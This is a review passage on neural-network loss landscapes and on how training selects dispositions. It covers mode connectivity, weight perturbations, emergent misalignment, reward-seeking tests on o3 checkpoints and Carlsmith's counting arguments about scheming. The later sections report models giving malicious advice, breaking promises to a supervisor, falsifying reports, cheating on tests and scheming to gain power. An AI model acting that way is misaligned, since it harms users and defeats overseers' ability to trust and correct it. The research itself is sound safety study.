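The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss. At the midpoint, every weight is the average of two unrelated numbers, which partly cancel out. If both sets of weights have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, the averages have only about 71 per cent of that standard deviation, and a network with weights shrunk this much is hard to train further.

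A curved path can avoid the problem, but Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that the 2018 evidence was weaker than it looked. An error in the code for Garipov's method had restricted it to networks that were already close together. Tian and colleagues also ran Draxler's method four times, and the highest training loss along its paths ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network and about 0.01 for a well-trained one on the same task.

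Their own method changes one network into the other a layer at a time:

1. Move one layer's weights a small part of the way towards the other network.
2. Rescale them to restore their original spread.
3. Train the network for a few steps to bring the loss back down, then rescale again.
4. Repeat until the layer has arrived, then go on to the next layer in the order in which data flow through the network.

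The researchers repeated this at least ten times for each of three kinds of image classifier, with a different pair of networks each time. The training loss stayed below 0.1 throughout. With more tuning, they kept it below 0.006 along one path. The method also joined networks trained with different settings. Tian and colleagues suggest that all the networks SGD finds for a task may lie in one connected low-loss region, though no theory establishes this.

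Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the method to a network that generates pictures of flowers and one that matches photographs with captions. They connected one pair of networks of each kind, which took 59 and 77 hours of computing. Training accuracy never fell below 95 per cent along their path between the caption networks, but fell to 5 per cent along the path from Draxler's method.

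Like the accessible paths that Greenbury and colleagues counted in RNA, these paths can exist without a search ever taking them. The method steers towards a known destination and corrects any rise in loss after every step, whereas ordinary training has no such destination to steer towards.

The paths are also neutral only in training loss, the measure used to build them. For one type of classifier, the loss on test images rose partway along the path while the training loss stayed low. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures at each of 41 points on the path between their two picture generators. Pictures from the middle of the path were generally worse than those from the ends, although the training loss was about the same.

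### Optimisers and separate components

If some low-loss regions are not connected to each other, the training method could determine which one a network ends up in. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* that this can happen with AdamW and Muon, two common alternatives to plain SGD. Their proof uses a network with only two hidden neurons.

The obstacle appears in a simplified network with two neurons, where the inputs are 1 and −1 and the right answer to both is 1. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it can respond to only one of the inputs. The two neurons must therefore respond to different inputs. For them to swap, the first neuron's weight must change sign and so pass through zero, where that neuron responds to neither input. The second neuron can respond to only one, so the network outputs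 0 for the other, which gives a squared-error loss of ½. RNA has a similar obstacle, since reversing a base pair by single mutations means breaking it first.

Here the two components are mirror images that compute the same function. Zhang and colleagues used more pairs of opposite inputs, which the neurons can divide up in ways that are not mirror images. If AdamW converges, the solution's largest weight is below some limit. Muon instead limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. For some data these two limits select different components, and the loss rises to at least ½ somewhere on every path between them.

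Extra neurons remove the obstacle. Suppose two neurons in a four-neuron network give the right answers, while the other two have outgoing weights of zero. The idle pair can take on the incoming weights of a different solution without affecting the output. One can then turn down the first pair's outgoing weights while turning up the second pair's. Both pairs give the right answers, so any weighted average of the two does as well. The proof for wide networks builds on this idea, first merging neurons with similar jobs to free some up. It shows that, in a wide enough network with one hidden layer, all the solutions that satisfy one optimiser's limit are connected. The AdamW and Muon sets may or may not touch, but both lie in a single connected region of zero loss.

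In their experiments with small versions of GPT-2, networks trained with AdamW and Muon did not end up in separate components. The researchers first rearranged one network's internal parts to match the other's, which leaves its outputs unchanged, and then joined the two with a path that bends once. Between networks trained with the same optimiser, the loss on the bent path rose by 0.01 to 0.06 above the level expected from the two ends, compared with 0.18 to 0.45 on a straight line. On one example path from an AdamW network to a Muon network, the loss started at 3.51, ended at 3.48 and was at most 3.55 at the points measured.

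Along that path, a measure of how evenly a weight matrix acts in different directions rose steadily from 61 to 140, so the path passes through networks unlike those that either optimiser usually produces. Some of these did better on text from a different source than the networks at the two ends would suggest. Low-loss paths can therefore lead to useful networks that training rarely finds on its own.

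### The same loss from different cues

Two networks with the same training loss may use different information. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether low-loss paths join such networks. They added a box three pixels wide to photographs of ten kinds of object, and the box's position indicated the kind of object. A network trained on these images mostly relied on the box, while one trained on the plain photographs did not use it. Both did well on images with a correctly placed box.

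A simple curved path of low loss joined the two networks. When the researchers moved the box in the images to a random position, the first network's accuracy fell sharply and the second's did not change. Behaviour on the altered images must therefore have changed somewhere along the path. The path was neutral for the training task but not for the altered one, much as a bacterial mutation can be harmless until gluconate is the only food.

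Lubana and colleagues also prove that, if a network has enough spare weights, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, whatever cues they use. A curved path between two networks is therefore no evidence that they work in the same way. Straight paths are more informative. The researchers found no straight low-loss path between the network that used the box and the one that didn't, even after rearranging the neurons to match. They conjecture that if no such rearrangement gives two networks a straight low-loss path, the networks must rely on different cues.

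Further training also may not follow a path, even when one exists. The researchers trained networks on images, 60 per cent of which had the box, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 2,500 images without it. With a small step size, the fine-tuned networks classified 75.8 per cent of plain images correctly, but only 17.5 per cent when a box was in a random position. When the box was correct but the photograph behind it was random, the networks still gave the box's answer in 90.1 per cent of cases.

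Lubana and colleagues then added two terms to the loss. One pushed the network to weights with a barrier on the straight line back to its old ones, and the other made it represent images with and without the box in similar ways. Accuracy on plain images was about the same, at 74.1 per cent, so testing on those alone would hardly have distinguished the two sets of networks. But accuracy with a misplaced box was now 73.4 per cent, and the correct box on a random photograph produced the matching answer only 8.8 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give.

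### Robustness to random changes

The nearest equivalent of a genotype's robustness in a neural network is how often the network performs as before when someone adds a small random number to every weight. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured this with tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the region of stable scores a basin, and found that larger models had larger basins. The scores of a model with half a billion weights declined more smoothly.

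The researchers plotted only one random direction for each landscape because other directions gave nearly identical results. They also ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. It showed with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions left the model's safety score intact when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight.

The basin's floor is flat because each answer is marked either right or wrong. When the researchers instead scored the model by the probabilities it assigned to answers, performance changed smoothly. Inside the basin, the model's wording often changed while its final answer stayed correct. As with the ribozymes that Bendixsen and colleagues studied, the extent of the neutral region depends on what counts as working.

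This tolerance does not extend to every direction. Chen and colleagues used gradients to look for the most damaging direction, and even the shortest move they tested along it destroyed all the abilities they measured. Fine-tuning usually did less damage than moving in that direction, but could do more than random noise. Ten training steps on harmful examples broke the safety behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B but left its other scores intact.

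Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee that covers every direction, but it is very weak. Suppose that a model scores p on average when its weights have random noise of standard deviation σ. After someone moves the weights a distance D in any direction, the average score with the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. If p is 0.9, σ is 0.003 and D is also 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.61. But in a model with 7 billion weights, noise of that size moves the weights a total distance of about 250, because the small changes add up over so many dimensions. The guarantee thus covers moves more than 80,000 times shorter than the random ones that the model tolerates.

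Robustness to random weight changes still seems to help with ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues widened the basin of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights by adding noise to the weights during training. The model then lost less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on new data.

### Better performers nearby

In RNA, more robust shapes also tend to be more evolvable, with more new shapes one mutation away. Large language models may also combine the two properties, according to *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026). Gan and Isola took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, made 1,000 altered copies of each by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, and tested the copies on reasoning tasks.

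Random changes to the small models' weights almost never improved performance much. The fraction of changes that raised a model's score by a given margin grew steadily with model size, whichever margin Gan and Isola chose. They call the surroundings of a large model a "thicket" of solutions. Scherlis and Belrose's estimates suggest that drawing a trained language model's weights from scratch is hopeless, but random draws close to an already trained model can find improvements.

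The improved copies were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 altered copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. Copies that did unusually well on one task often did badly on others, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. The neighbourhood around the original model therefore contains many kinds of behaviour, not just one better model.

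A much smaller experiment suggests that the variety comes from initial training on a mixture of curves. Gan and Isola made random changes to a simple network for continuing curves, then tested it on a straight line. Without any initial training, the changes had almost no effect on its predictions. After training on lines alone, the network already continued the line almost perfectly, so the changes could not improve it. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and other curves, the changes produced many different continuations, and some followed the line closely.

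Gan and Isola turn thickets into a training method. They create up to 5,000 altered copies of a model, choose the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and combine their answers to each new question by vote. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the score of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 58.8 to 76.4 per cent and that of a 3-billion-weight model from 79.8 to 87.1 per cent. The method didn't help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown.

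Many of these gains did not come from better reasoning. Under a strict marking scheme, the 3-billion-weight model scored 86.7 per cent after 3,000 guesses. Of its improvement, 19.0 percentage points (about 60 per cent) came from problems that the original model had solved but written up in the wrong format, and the other 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. A single altered copy did much worse than 50 voting together, and voting also improved models trained by standard methods.

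### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that most of them do not require new weights. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and, in these tests, outputs the one with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added a random number to each token's score. Each set of random numbers stayed the same for every step and every question, so it consistently favored some tokens over others. They then selected the 50 sets that performed best on a small number of examples and took a vote among the answers those sets produced, as Gan and Isola had done with altered weights.

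The table gives accuracy in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights. In "Voting only", the unchanged model answered each question 50 times with some randomness and the most common answer won, with no selection beforehand.

| Task | Unchanged model | Altered weights, 5,000 tries | Voting only | Altered token scores, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
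| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 81.3 |
| OlympiadBench (harder problems) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| ROCStories (stories) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 42.7 |

With 1,000 tries each on MATH-500, altered weights scored 74.7 per cent and altered token scores scored 81.3 per cent. With 5,000 tries each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Of the other six, altered token scores did better on the three that involved reasoning tasks and worse on the three that did not.

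Voting alone explains much of the gain in this model. Selection matters more in weaker models, whose random answers are less often right. For a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown, voting alone reached at most 34.3 per cent and altered weights reached 37.4 per cent. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of the selected copies into a single network, it scored 62.0 per cent on MATH-500, slightly below the original model, so the selected changes did not point towards a common better solution.

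These results undermine the claim that the voting gains reveal task experts hidden near the original weights. They do less to explain why single changes help more often in large models. Dufour and colleagues argue that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the token scores. A linear approximation of that shift predicted 90 per cent of the changed tokens at a noise level of 0.001, but only 47 per cent at 0.004 and 25 per cent at 0.006. Gan and Isola counted improvements at 0.005, where this approximation would probably be poor. Dufour and colleagues' language experiments also stop at about 7 billion weights, and they do not rule out useful structure near the weights of larger models.

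The comparison with evolvability partly holds despite the reply. New phenotypes count towards evolvability whatever mechanism produces them, and a random preference for certain tokens does produce new behaviour, though it doesn't add any new ability to reason.

### The width of a behaviour's region

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose that random changes find a behaviour when the region that produces it is wide. They first looked for the simplest change that would adapt a model to a task. They found it was enough to add one list of numbers, the same for every input, to the model's internal state at each layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this "shift" raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, about the same as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with far more adjustable numbers. They conclude that the model already had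 the abilities and needed only this shift to use them.

They then trained shifts for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or repeating the last word of the input. To measure the region in which each shift worked, they scaled it up or down and rotated it until it lost half its effect. The typical shift could shrink to 0.61 times its trained size, grow to 1.86 times, or turn by 50 degrees before reaching that point. Shifts from separate training runs for the same behaviour usually lay in one connected region, since the lowest point on a straight line between two of them kept a median of 99 per cent of the effect.

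Gröger and colleagues ran the random search by altering each model's weights 300 times, keeping the 20 best copies and testing them on new inputs. None of the searches in the narrowest quarter of regions found a copy that still did better on the new inputs, compared with 17 per cent of searches in the widest quarter. On GSM8K, the search succeeded in 12 of 18 models, but on average only about a fifth of the 20 selected copies kept an advantage on new questions. Many apparent improvements in such a search are therefore probably due to luck on the examples used for selection.

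The link between width and success is only suggestive. The researchers measured width by shifting internal states, whereas the search changed weights. The trained shift also tended to produce behaviours with wider regions more strongly, so width and success could both reflect how easily a model produces the behaviour.

If the explanation is right, width acts much like the chance φ that a mutation produces a given RNA shape, and behaviours with larger regions nearby are found sooner. But even in the widest quarter, 83 per cent of the random searches failed, although training had already found a shift for the same behaviour. So a directed search can reach behaviours that 300 random changes nearby do not.

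Earlier training also affects which behaviours are easy to reach. Gröger and colleagues took OLMo-2-7B at several stages of its initial training and tried to make it answer in each of 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 of them, while a fixed shift succeeded with only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well.

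## Training experiments on which disposition a model learns

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a particular way across many situations. Models with different dispositions may behave identically on the same training data, so researchers test them where the dispositions lead to different actions. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right end.

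### Broad and narrow misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found that it also occurs under reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

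A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved normally would also have fitted Betley's training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigated why models learn the broad disposition instead of this narrow one. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict that models would learn the broad disposition.

Soligo and colleagues generated ordinary questions with subtly wrong answers on topics such as medicine and extreme sports. They then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on this data, and every model became broadly misaligned. Some of the models' answers praised AI as superior to humans, and one advised doctors to perform unnecessary surgery for the money.

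Different datasets changed the models in much the same way. The researchers subtracted a model's average internal state during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. In a model with 14 billion weights, the difference is a list of 5,120 numbers, which represents a direction. Adding this list to the original model's internal state made it broadly misaligned, and removing the direction from misaligned models made them behave well again, even when they had been trained on a different dataset from the one used to find it. Lists from different datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

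A model could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce this narrow disposition. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. When good advice on other topics was mixed in, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the examples bad, and with fewer bad examples it learned neither disposition well.

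The researchers then added a penalty for changing the model's answers on non-medical topics, based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's word probabilities are from the original's. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the models became broadly misaligned again. Training therefore needed the penalty to reach the narrow solution, but can move from there to the broad one without it.

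### Loss, size, stability and influence

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions directly for three kinds of change to the model: a single list of numbers added to its internal state, a small set of adjustable weights, and a larger set of adjustable weights.

The researchers first scaled each solution up and down and measured the training loss at each size. The broad solution reached a low loss with a smaller change to the model. Fine-tuning moves in small steps from the original model, so a solution that requires less change is easier to reach, just as a sequence two mutations away is easier to reach than one ten mutations away. But the gradient must also lead toward that solution.

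The broad solution also had the lower loss when each was scaled to its best size. In evolutionary terms it is fitter, so the two are not neutral alternatives, and training would tend to favour the broad one even if both were equally easy to find.

A model trained only on medical questions does better by being misaligned everywhere, possibly because the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and each failure adds a lot to the loss. The loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word in the training example. Suppose the narrow model gives the right word a probability of 0.9 in 95 per cent of cases, but only 0.01 in the other 5 per cent, when it fails to recognise the topic. Its average loss is 0.33. A broad model that always gives the right word a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22, although it is usually less confident.

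To measure stability, the researchers replaced part of each solution x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

For any amount of noise ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the broad solution's. This makes the broad solution easier to reach, because a search can land further from its centre and still have a low loss, and because the noise in SGD tends to push weights towards flat regions.

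The last measure was how much each solution affected the model's predictions on ordinary text like that used in initial training. For a change to the model of a given size, the broad solution altered these predictions more. This suggests that initial training had already built a general concept of misalignment, which fine-tuning only had to strengthen. If so, the starting model would matter as much as the fine-tuning data. However, Soligo and colleagues did no experiments on initial training, and they describe this measure as still poorly defined.

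None of these measurements gives the volume of parameter space that produces a disposition. Stability comes closest because it resembles the robustness of a genotype, but robustness is a poor guide to a disposition's share of the space, especially when the space has thousands of dimensions and a slightly wider region can have vastly more volume. That share also depends on how many separate regions produce the disposition, and nobody has counted them.

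The experiment shows which of two dispositions a particular set-up favours. The researchers chose both dispositions in advance and designed a penalty to obtain one of them, so the comparison cannot measure how large a share either makes up of all the dispositions that fit the data, let alone of all possible goals. Soligo and colleagues also have not tested whether they can use their measures to predict an unknown result.

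### Other schedules and other data

If the narrow solution is merely hard to find, a different way of training might find it without a penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised it again, which can move a network from one low-loss region to another. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than the other. The largest difference in behaviour among these pairs was small, and it shrank as they tested more questions, as expected if it were mostly chance.

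Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs may all have ended in the same low-loss region, or in different regions that all produce broad misalignment. Either would fit the results of Soligo and colleagues. But the search covered only a few schedules for one model and one dataset, and every run started from the same weights. It is therefore weak evidence about what else the weight space contains.

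The same researchers also collected real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Fine-tuning on the most down-voted answers made models broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on the most up-voted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Some of the effect may therefore come from models losing their earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain. The results also depended on the starting model, whose internal state on reading a question, before any fine-tuning, predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well the fine-tuned model behaved on different questions.

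Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, examined how easily the effect can be reversed. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first round reproduced the misalignment. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to remove it, and the second round of bad advice had little effect.

The immunity was largely an artefact of answer length. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. But their main correction concerns recovery, and they did not repeat the comparison between broad and narrow solutions. Their result does show that a model can respond to a feature of the data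 that researchers did not mean to vary.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This is close enough to natural selection that Soubki, Tan and Cranmer arrived at an equation George Price published in 1970 to describe evolving populations (*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

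Give every possible answer a score s for some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait level is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two, provided that each answer's trait score stays fixed. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the trait appears in 60 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If a training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8, the trait rises from 40 to 44 per cent of answers, although the grader never looked at it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

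One experiment trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a hint that another person had suggested one of the four options. The grader rewarded only correct answers. After 100 training steps, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Always following hints that were right half the time would have earned only half the reward of solving every problem. Training therefore settled, at least for those 100 steps, on a disposition far from the best available.

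The Price equation accounted closely for the rise, but it is true by definition and needs the probabilities from after the training step, so it explains changes instead of forecasting them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that can forecast. Let π be the fraction of answers that show a behaviour, and let g be the number of standard deviations by which their rewards exceed those of other answers. The log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), then grow at a rate of about

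2cgπ(1 − π),

where c is a constant that sets the speed of learning. The factor π is there because a behaviour gains only from answers that display it. The factor 1 − π is there because a common behaviour raises the group's average, which reduces its own advantage. The report's developers fitted c to one training run and reused it for others. They found that starting prevalence and reward advantage together predicted changes better than starting prevalence alone.

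If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 0.1 per cent of answers takes about nine times as long to reach 50 per cent as one that starts in 1 per cent, and it would need about nine times the reward advantage to spread as quickly. Rare RNA shapes are at a similar disadvantage.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights. One of the experiments by Soubki and colleagues used a table that stores a separate probability for every answer. In such a table, a trait cannot spread if no answer that comes up in training displays it. In a language model, a training step also changes the probabilities of answers that never came up. This is how training on examples of bad medical advice can produce malicious answers on other topics.

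### Reward-seeking

A model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two dispositions produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between them by changing what the model had learned about its grader.

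They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The documents had to cover both parties because a model trained only on the grader's preferences might generalize them to everyone else.

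In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish a programming task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, involving falsified reports, showed a similar pattern.

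Højmark and colleagues also used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on, whether the documents said it conflicted with users, leadership or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the balance between them changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later versions of the model had simply absorbed the documents better. The grader's growing influence was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

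The method also gave sensible results for models whose disposition the researchers knew. It usually identified which party a model had learned to please, but did poorly with a model trained to please users. It also detected a change in models whose training by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on programming tests. On one coding preference, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in one of these models, compared with 33 in the original model. In another, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

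The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

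### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A developer can correct many wrong dispositions by varying the training. An agent that only runs right would lose reward on levels with the coin in different places. A reward-seeker is not penalised by variety in the same way, because it scores well wherever it correctly guesses what the grader will reward.

Variety may even help reward-seeking, according to a toy model in *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. When initial probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

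The formula in the Beam report shows how such a boundary can arise. Suppose there are N environments, each with its own trick for getting a high score, and one general strategy that works equally well in all of them. Each trick gains only from training in its own environment, while the general strategy gains from training in all N, so it gains N times as much. The time a rare behaviour takes to spread is roughly inversely proportional to its starting prevalence, so the general strategy spreads first if its starting prevalence is more than 1/N of a typical trick's. With 1,000 environments, a strategy that starts in one answer in 50,000 would overtake tricks that start in one answer in 100.

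The calculation assumes that practice in one environment strengthens the general strategy equally in all the others. A real model might learn to seek reward only in programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context. The calculation also leaves out honest problem-solving, which also works across environments. Variety favours general strategies over narrow tricks, but it does not alone determine which general strategy the model learns.

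Most arguments about how traits spread in training are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test such arguments.

### Repeated runs

Repeating a training run with different random choices is the most direct way to estimate how often each disposition arises, because a single run produces only one of the possible outcomes. Zhong (2026) did 60 runs for *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which Zhong describes as mostly a toy project. In each run, a model with 2 billion weights answered questions, largely about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Zhong used two ways of asking for the reward, with 30 runs for each.

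All the runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but they ended very differently. Some models' answers included claims to have feelings. Other kinds of answer included expressions of loyalty to the Party or claims to deserve full marks. There was no outside standard for a good answer, so small accidents early in a run could probably reinforce themselves. Most training has a much more definite reward, so its outcomes may vary less.

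Repeated runs can be used to estimate how often one training method produces a given disposition from one starting model, but they are a poor guide to rare outcomes. In a set of sixty runs, a disposition that arises 5 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of never appearing, and one that arises 1 per cent of the time is more likely than not to be missed.

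## Arguments from the number of possible goals

Developers cannot train a future AI system thousands of times to see how often each goal arises, so some writers argue from the number of goals it could have. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong that criticises this reasoning, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals.
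2. Only a tiny share of those goals are compatible with human survival.
3. We have no good reason to think that training strongly favours that share.
4. So training will probably produce some other goal.

The first two premises are about what share of possible goals are of a given kind, while the conclusion is about how reachable those goals are in training. Premise 3 has to connect the two, but our not knowing which goals training favours doesn't show that it favours none.

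In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training does not determine which goal an AI acquires. An AI trained to paint a barn red might acquire a preference for red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn red. The example supports the claim that many goals are compatible with good performance, but not that they are equally likely.

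Salisbury's argument about proteins had the same form. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument about goals with creationist versions of Salisbury's and gives much the same answer as Maynard Smith, that things that work resemble other things that work and that a search starts from what already exists. Gyges thinks we should ask which paths through the space of possible minds are reachable. But we know that evolution found working proteins, so an argument that it couldn't must contain a mistake. We can't reject the argument about goals in this way, because nobody has yet seen which goals a superintelligent AI ends up with.

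### Counting schemers

A more careful version concerns scheming. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Training scores a model over limited stretches of activity, called episodes. A model with a goal that extends beyond the episode might earn high reward now so that training leaves its goal alone. Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" runs:

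1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model must value gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have a very wide range of long-term goals, because any of them can give it a reason to earn high reward.
3. So, among models that earn high reward, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers.
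4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Factories make cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars, because people select the arrangement. Carlsmith's argument allows for selection by counting only the models that earn high reward. But its last step infers how likely training is to produce a kind of model from that kind's share of the high-reward models, and Carlsmith does not rely on this step. The inference would be valid if training were equally likely to produce each of these models, but training may favour one kind over another. Similarly, a person who prefers Mexican food may still eat it in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

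A lopsided count may also be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind. If each training step halved this ratio, 100 steps would cancel the schemers' advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. However, each step would have to remove a larger share of schemer-like goals than of other goals, since removing half of each kind leaves the ratio unchanged. Schemers earn high reward by definition, but Carlsmith's main hope is that scheming requires extra reasoning, for instance about when to stop cooperating, and that this reduces the model's performance.

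The argument Carlsmith finds persuasive is the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith calls the argument unprincipled and informal.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that training picks high-reward goals in proportion to their number, and that otherwise it never produces a schemer. If schemer-like goals outnumber the rest by 1,000 to one, the overall chance of a schemer is 9.99 per cent. If the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ to one, the chance rises only to 10 per cent. Once the ratio is large, the overall chance depends almost entirely on how likely training is to pick goals in proportion to their number.

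In *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*, Carlsmith puts the chance of substantial scheming at about 25 per cent for a model somewhat above human level that was trained by standard methods on varied long tasks. The figure, which Carlsmith describes as a gut estimate, assumes that the model coherently pursues goals and understands its situation.

### The nearest goal that earns high reward

The count plays a different role in Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*. This argument starts when a model comes to understand that it is in training and how training works:

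1. At that point, the model's goal probably does not earn the maximum reward.
2. The model now knows enough to scheme.
3. The easiest way for SGD to raise its reward to the maximum is to turn it into a schemer.
4. So SGD does that.

The third step relies on the number of schemer-like goals. If they are very common, one is likely to be close to whatever goal the model already has. By "close", Carlsmith means roughly that the reward rises most steeply in that direction. The argument is already about reachability, because it depends on where the search starts and what lies nearby. How common these goals are matters much as it does in RNA, where a shape that more sequences fold into is more likely to be one mutation away.

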